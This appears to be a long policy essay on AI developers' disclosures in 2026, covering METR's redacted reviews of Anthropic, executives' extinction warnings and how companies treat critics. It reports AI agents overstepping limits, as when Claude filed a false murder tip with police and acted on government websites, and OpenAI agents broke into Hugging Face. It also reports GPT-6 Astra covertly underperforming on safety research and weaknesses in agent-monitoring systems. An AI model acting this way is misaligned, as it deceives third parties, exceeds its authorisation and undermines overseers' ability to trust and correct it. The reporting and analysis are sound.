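| Week of 5 October | Anthropic tells Philadelphia police about the tip |
| 9 October | The police announce it in the morning; Anthropic publishes its report in the evening; the White House says Anthropic notified it that day |
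| 13 October | Google publishes its training error |
| 4 November | OpenAI publishes its findings on GPT-6 Astra |

The false tip came from a test in which Haiku was supposed to carry out example tasks on random web pages. It found a page about a murder case and used the tip form to say that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic described the incidents in its report as less severe than some earlier ones, with "minimal real-world impact".

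Officials were harsher. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the Philadelphia police, who called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic had told them that the tip came from an automated testing process, which it stopped after discovering the problem. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement describing the wider set of incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, issued the statement, and officials announced the same day that AI companies must now notify the people affected by such incidents.

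Anthropic noticed the tip in late September, about ten weeks after it was made, and then took perhaps two more weeks to tell the police. The longer delay before discovery suggests poor monitoring more than concealment, though two weeks is still a long time to leave a false witness statement with the police.

The timing of Anthropic's statement that Claude gave Philadelphia police a false murder tip proves little about the company's motives. Konnath (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*, reported the story at 11.32 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and companies often release bad news on Friday evenings, when few people are paying attention. But the police had already made the tip public that morning, so Anthropic could hardly have waited until Monday.

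The report did not name the affected organisations, which Anthropic said was because some of them had asked it not to. Some of the names became public in other ways. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that a State Department spokesman confirmed that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications, all incomplete. Outsiders have also found incidents. *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, from the Russian news site The Insider, reports that the research laboratory Transluce detected a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's website by agents that probably belonged to OpenAI.

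A developer can notify officials fully and still give them a misleading explanation. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' earlier hacking was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back the letter. Calvin cited it among his criticisms, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

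### What METR read and what it could publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one, and its verdicts have become more critical. METR (2025) found that the redactions in the 2025 pilot were accurately marked and, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic gave in public. In March 2026, METR again read an unredacted text and judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). But in May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

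*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the public report would have come away too confident.

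The next assessment was much deeper, but less of its evidence was made public. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic excluded some especially sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld information in a small number of cases.

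METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

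METR wrote about 100 pages and could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drove the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

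McCandlish's second reason is serious. In September Amodei had urged the whole industry to slow down, and it would have been odd to publish a method for going faster two months later. But both reasons apply to the same facts. A method that would help rivals go faster is also worth money to the company that has it, especially one about to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have cut if it had cared only about safety.

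Thezvi notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that could stop the acceleration. The most important question about the future is whether one will. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that result, and its view had changed several times during the assessment. Without the analysis, an economist who suspected that METR had overlooked a bottleneck would have little information for checking this.

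METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

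Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". McCandlish had already promised an update on the company's position, so METR's review may not have caused the announcement. Still, investors and the public could now compare two accounts of the same threshold.

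### The terms for assessors

In 2026 the companies began to admit embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with access to internal information and some right to publish what they find. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October, and compared six METR staff with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

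| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part; did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews, with a few refusals | Could redact anything not already public; removed most of the key evidence |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
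| Four groups embedded at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each group | Groups publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The new terms at Anthropic improve on the old ones, because a company with a veto can block an unwelcome review entirely. They cover only METR, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has given access to a wider range of groups, so one group is more likely to notice what another misses, but the agreed scope could keep an assessor from seeing the most important evidence. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI at first planned for it to spend two days on site, then invited it back twice because the data had been insufficient.

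Delaying an assessment can matter as much as cutting material from it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so an assessment published three months late might describe a model the company had already replaced. Much will also depend on what "narrow" and "confidential" mean in practice. METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is encouraging here. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

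METR has also kept the right to tell readers when a company has cut something and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material, which makes redaction less dangerous. In November it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the Atomic Energy Commission's two-page letter in 1965 had no such information.

### Can an assessor stand in for the public?

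Suppose the invented laboratory lets an outside filter specialist read every test result and the engineer's objection, but allows her to publish only her conclusion that the risk to the city is about 1 in 300. Residents now have a better figure than the safety staff's 1 in 1,000. But another specialist can't check it, and residents can't tell whether it rests on the engineer's argument or her own.

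Outside assessors of AI have already caught errors by examining material withheld from the public. METR learned from withheld examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, and from internal data that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Updates* describes how two outsiders, one of them from METR, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new vulnerabilities. Publishing every detail of such weaknesses could help someone exploit them. For this kind of work, a competent outsider with full access may well do better than a public debate in which nobody has access.

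The assessor can also be wrong, and redaction prevents outsiders from checking its assessment against the full evidence. Harold Lewis's group could criticise the Reactor Safety Study in 1978, and the industry could then criticise Lewis's group, because everyone could read the study. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. As Infobae summarises it, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. A second assessor with the same access would help, since it could at least report that it interpreted the evidence differently.

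Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment from the AI companies, though it uses access and tokens (units of AI use) that they provide. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it does not urgently need anyone's money. The conservative outlet TheBlaze objects to METR's personal ties in *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). It says that METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate and colleague of Amodei's, and that several of its staff have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. These ties are a fair reason for caution, but METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports in public, which is hard to explain if its job is to protect the company.

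A more basic weakness is that the companies choose their assessors, negotiate the scope and could refuse to renew the arrangement. METR recognised in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer that set out to game a review. Assessors can also leak companies' secrets. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Each additional outsider who holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target, which is a reason to keep the number of outsiders small.

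An assessor does not have the authority to accept a risk for everyone else, but publishing METR's estimate at least gave legislators and voters a specific rate, with its range of uncertainty, to dispute. Most of them do not need to know the training methods to decide whether they object.

Anthropic and METR should not decide alone what to cut, because neither answers to anyone the public elected. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Thezvi supports the idea and thinks Congress should ask for the full METR report. A congressional committee could read the missing pages in private and judge whether they were honestly described as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its members might understand less than METR's researchers do, but they could order changes, and voters could remove them.

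## Do AI developers' warnings inform the public, frighten it or sell the product?

The companies that remove evidence from reports on their models talk freely about the dangers of AI in general. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI developers warned that their technology could escape human control. Companies with harmful products have usually played down the harm, as tobacco firms did when they cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, so people reasonably ask what AI executives gain from these warnings.

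AI developers' warnings might help people understand a danger and what they could do about it. They might frighten people without teaching them much. Or they might help sell the product, by impressing investors and customers or by bringing about laws that suit the company. The same warning can inform, frighten and sell, since informing and frightening are effects on the audience, while selling benefits the speaker.

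### The warnings of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 19,000-word essay at the start of the year. Semafor summarised it as arguing that world-transforming AI could be two years away and might seize power, help autocrats repress people or help individuals make biological weapons. In July he called for mandatory safety testing. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that a day later more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI down if it began to advance beyond human control.

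On 12 September, four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

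He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considered current models worth studying and believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies accept embedded assessors, that developers in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

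Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably. In a statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI and that a few people could use AI to dominate everyone else. He added that "we do not mean 'stopping'" by pacing.

The proposals became more specific in November. On the 22nd, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI better. He thought AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits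 on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

OpenAI wanted to set these limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For example, if it assigns 1/2 to one word and 1/8 to the next, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

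Hours before OpenAI's essay appeared, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the two plans. Amodei would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model's training or release, and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among companies and leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman wrote in the post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, but the plan gives governments no specific part in that decision.

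Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Pachocki had already conceded that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Kaplan also thought the measure would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. That objection also matters for safety, because GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research had grown during reinforcement learning.

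### Do the warnings inform people?

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described in 1995 how organisations learn to communicate about risk. They start by trying to get the numbers right, assuming that this is enough. When it isn't, they tell people the numbers, and then explain what they mean. Next they point out that people have accepted similar risks before, or that the benefits make this one worth taking. Later they learn to treat people with respect, and eventually to make them partners.

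Congressman Ro Khanna, quoted in ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), compared AI executives to a priesthood that speaks Latin to keep everyone else uninformed, and challenged Amodei to state his probability of doom. Amodei had already put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent the year before. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent. These figures describe different outcomes over different periods, so they do not show that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger.

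Bare percentages are also hard to dispute. A specialist could challenge either of the two estimates behind the invented laboratory's 1 in 1,000, but a figure of 25 per cent given on its own leaves outsiders with no underlying estimates to challenge.

Amodei's essay was more informative than his percentage, because outsiders could check some of it. METR's November assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, supported the first of Amodei's two reasons. His forecast about the internet is harder to test. If no group of agents has taken over the internet by September 2027, he could say that a group could have done it but did not try, or that the industry's precautions worked.

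Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that AI companies use unreleased models weeks before the public does and have early data on future models months ahead, so their warnings are often about progress that no one else can see. These warnings may therefore contain real information. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, so the public has to take much of the warning on trust.

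People also need to know what to do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed 127 articles on messages designed to arouse fear, and found that the messages generally influenced attitudes and behaviour, and worked better if they told people how to reduce the danger. While a frightened smoker can quit, people frightened of superintelligence can do little except vote, write to a representative or join a campaign. Warnings that propose a specific law are therefore more useful to them than warnings that only describe a catastrophe.

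### Do they cause panic?

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) uses "panic" more broadly than disaster researchers do. They usually mean fear that drives people to flee or act in ways that endanger themselves and others. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for half a century, found that this is rare. By the researchers' definition, the members of Congress who arranged briefings on AI in September were not panicking.

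A false alarm in Hawaii shows how people respond to a terrifying warning. On 13 January 2018, officials mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state saying that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Government health researchers later studied Twitter posts about it. While the threat seemed real, people expressed fear, but they also passed on the news and tried to find out if it was true. Afterwards, many complained that they had not known what to do, and some said they no longer trusted the authorities. The posts are an incomplete record, since people running for shelter had less time to write them, but they suggest that the worst faults were the error itself and the lack of useful instructions.

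Long-term fear may also contribute to violence. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder after an alleged petrol-bomb attack on Altman's home. Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* reports that, according to court documents, he also planned to harm other AI executives and investors. The previous week someone had shot at an Indianapolis legislator's home and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Altman wrote afterwards that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". It is unclear whether executives' warnings influenced either attack, and the Indianapolis note concerned a local grievance, not extinction.

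Americans certainly dislike AI, according to these polls from 2026:

| Pollster | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Early 2026 | 26% of 1,000 voters viewed AI positively |
| Gallup | Reported in August | Nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good |
| Quinnipiac | Reported in August | More than three-quarters trusted AI only rarely or sometimes |
| Pew | Reported in August | Most said AI was advancing too fast; few expected a net benefit over 20 years |
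| AP-NORC | September | 64% said AI had been developing "too fast" |
| ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos | Reported in October | A majority said AI was bad for society |

The AP-NORC figure comes from the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) and the NBC figure from Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. These answers don't show what people were afraid of. Someone could call AI's development "too fast" because she expects to lose her job, or because a data centre has raised her electricity bill. The NBC poll came months before the September warnings, so they cannot explain why AI was already unpopular.

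Earlier warnings might be part of the explanation. The same Axios article describes fear of AI as largely an American phenomenon and cites a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80 per cent of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But the two countries differ in many ways, including how freely people can criticise technology companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of executives' speeches.

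### The charge that fear sells

The simplest version of the charge that warnings sell the product is that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone must also be powerful enough to do office work, so a frightening forecast would work as an advertisement. Such forecasts at least don't seem to put investors off. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, described the prospect of apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish". Consumers react differently, and several AI chief executives have privately told Axios that they fear a movement to ban AI.

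Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with the tobacco executives who called for more research, because AI companies draw attention to future dangers instead of disputing present ones. In his account, politicians before 2023 worried about discrimination, false information and faked images. Then, he says, executives began to speak of the end of civilisation, the president of the European Commission repeated their words, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, pointing out that armies already use AI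 to kill people.

Kayser-Bril infers the companies' purpose mostly from the order of events, and admits that a secret plan is unlikely. The AI Act passed in 2024 also gave developers of the most capable models duties that were not in the 2021 draft, which companies trying to distract lawmakers would not have wanted. Three experiments published in 2025 by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich also count against the claim. Their 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants more in any case. The experiments did not test lawmakers, who have limited time and might still neglect one problem for the other.

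The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve it rather than the public. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025 and that Amodei rejected the charge. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were "creating a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. If only a few trusted companies may build powerful AI, they no longer have to worry about new competitors.

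Dave Karpf, a critic who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he says. But his *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, for example by requiring other companies to adopt tests it already performs. Karpf also doubts that embedded assessors can stay independent without government backing, since many would be tempted by far better-paid jobs at the company they were assessing. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, noticed that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre and preferred to choose their own assessors.

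These criticisms were fair in September. Amodei's November proposal answers part of them, because an agency with the power to block a model could block Anthropic's. A waiting period before using a much stronger model would also be hardest on whichever company had one, and Anthropic was among the leaders. Whether a rule protects existing companies from new competitors depends on whom it covers. California's Senate Bill 53 places its main duties on large developers, so it does little to keep small ones out. An expensive licence for every company that trains a model would be a much greater barrier to them.

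The companies' lobbying has been less reassuring than their essays. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that Anthropic, which had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, circulated a bill that would have done so and then retreated from parts of it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of making vague proposals while wanting to stop states from regulating. A company can believe AI is dangerous and still prefer one lenient federal law to several strict state ones.

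Other critics suspect different motives. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want to slow down because they are spending so much money. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto), Chinese state media saw an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Amodei's plan does include keeping advanced chips from China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and also fears human extinction, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk would dissipate the political will to act on that risk.

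### Who else gives the same warning

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) considers all the commercial explanations clearly false. He first points to experts with nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

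This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the concern. It is weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because experts at building AI may not be good at forecasting its effects, and worried researchers may be more willing to answer a survey about risk. Hinton also worked for Google until 2023, but he left so that he could speak freely, which makes a sales motive unlikely.

Alexander's second argument is that the founders worried about AI's dangers before they had companies. Amodei took part in a debate about superintelligence and human survival in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could learn to cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued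 existence.

An early warning is much better evidence of sincerity than a recent one. To use invented percentages, suppose an executive is equally likely to believe his own warnings or not, and that 90 per cent of believers would issue one, as would 60 per cent of cynics hoping to profit. Hearing the warning then raises the chance that he believes it only to 60 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.5). If 30 per cent of believers, but only 3 per cent of cynics, would also have said the same thing years before they had anything to sell, learning that he did raises the chance to about 94 per cent (0.27 ÷ 0.288). This is why the 2013 transcript is stronger evidence of sincerity than another essay would be.

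This defence fits some executives better than others. In 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence did not mention extinction. By 2026 he was warning again. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or said what suited OpenAI each time. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of Brockman, who co-wrote the November proposal. In 2017, when an adviser presented a plan to avert an AI arms race, Brockman reportedly kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

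If fear were an easy way to sell AI, other large technology companies would probably have used it sooner. For years the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia mostly dismissed or avoided the idea that AI could cause human extinction. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. Anthropic might still gain from a reputation for caution that those companies did not need. But its warnings have also encouraged campaigns to halt frontier AI, which no AI company wants.

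### Officials who want less warning

Much of the political pressure on AI developers in Washington has been to say less. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". Lawmakers and White House advisers told Curi that AI executives had become a political liability, partly because they alternate between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Even officials who favour AI wished the executives would stop talking and build their products safely.

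Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October to complain of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary", as Stan (2026) describes in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk more about national security.

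American law allows a company to sell shares in a dangerous venture as long as it discloses the serious risks to buyers. Anthropic's filing for its share sale stated that advanced models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant*. If Amodei had stopped warning the public, investors would have read about a danger that he no longer mentioned to anyone else. Exxon's advertisements differed from its scientists' findings in much the same way.

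Officials had a better complaint about what Anthropic left out. Amodei met Trump in late September without mentioning that the company's models had interfered with government websites, and one official told Curi that Anthropic was "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the government once it had finished reviewing the incidents. The White House could reasonably object that Anthropic had told it so little about these recent incidents while saying so much about what AI might do in future.

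The history of aviation offers a commercial argument for silence about risk. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) explains that by the 1930s airlines kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements, because each might make people think of a crash. In this view, a company that keeps mentioning safety implies that its industry is unsafe. But airlines have to give safety briefings and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, so passengers don't depend on advertisements to learn about the risks, whereas AI has no comparable system yet.

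Amodei had already answered the charge that he was turning people against AI. In a reply from August, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, he called the public's hostility "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people had suspected companies and governments for decades, and that a cheerful marketing campaign would not win them over. In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised, and people would trust them if they cured cancer.

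Research on trust partly supports Amodei. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported an experiment in which 103 students read 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant in their community and rated how each would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news reduced trust much more than good news increased it. This suggests that a publicity campaign would achieve little. But it also suggests that a false tip to the police might do more damage than a broken promise about medicine, so Amodei's explanation is probably incomplete.

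Only one of Slovic's news items raised trust substantially. In it, local citizens and environmentalists formed a board with the legal power to monitor the plant and shut it down. The students were judging imaginary events, and none was as good as a cure for cancer, so the study doesn't show how much trust a benefit that large would earn. Still, the result suggests that AI companies could gain trust by giving outsiders real power over them, and they could do that sooner than they could cure cancer.

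### Motive and truth

Suppose the laboratory's engineer, who says the filters have a 1 in 4 chance of failing, owns shares in a company that makes better ones. He would profit if people believed him. That is a good reason to test the filters before relying on his word, but his shares don't change the chance that the filters fail. Similarly, whether Amodei was sincere or wanted a higher share price doesn't affect how dangerous superintelligence is.

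A company's motive for issuing warnings matters most when outsiders can't test those warnings themselves, and they could learn more about that motive from what the company does than from what it writes. A company that believes its warnings should sometimes accept a loss because of them. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These decisions are some evidence that the companies believe their warnings, but outsiders can't tell how much money either company lost or whether it had other reasons to wait.

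However, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in August of their pledges to stop if the danger became too great, and told them that the moment had come, as IBTimes UK's *Sanders Warns AI Bosses To 'Stand by Your Words'* reports. *The Washington Post* noted in the autumn that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. This shows that the warnings have so far held the companies back less than their wording might suggest, but it does not prove hypocrisy, because slowing down does not mean stopping.

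Internal documents would be even better evidence. Memos exposed the tobacco companies because they showed executives denying in public what their scientists had told them. An AI company that used fear as marketing might have memos in which executives privately call the danger remote and discuss which warnings investors like best. Congress or a court could ask for such documents.

An experiment could measure how these warnings affect the public. Researchers could give one group Amodei's September essay, another a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in, and a third an unrelated article. They would test what each group knew about AI, how afraid they were, and how much they would pay for a Claude subscription. If the essay's readers were more afraid than the others but knew no more, the essay would have frightened them without informing them. If they also offered more for the subscription,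 Amodei's critics would have a much stronger case.

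## How do AI developers deal with their critics?

Outsiders learn much of what they know about AI companies' motives from critics, including the companies' own staff. A company can answer a criticism by publishing evidence, correcting a mistake or explaining why it disagrees. It can also put pressure on the critic, for example through a contract that penalises speech, a legal demand for private emails, or spending to defeat a political candidate. Such pressure, even when lawful, doesn't help other people judge whether the criticism is true, as an answer would.

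### What employees may say

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he believed it would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published company documents containing such a clause, which Altman had signed. He may have signed them without noticing the clause, but departing employees could not know that OpenAI would never use it. Within days OpenAI released former employees from their promise not to disparage it, unless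 it had made the same promise to them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about a risk after every other channel had failed.

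OpenAI agreed in its reply that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. A hotline meets part of the third request but not the last. The last request is the hardest for any company to grant, because an employee may be mistaken about a danger and cannot take back a secret once it is published.

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had similar clauses forbidding criticism, and promised not to enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

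California and the EU have since given employees some legal protection, and staff now oppose their employers quite openly. In *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, Fearn (2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that supports tighter safety rules. Its founders set it up partly to counter a network that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund.

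### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

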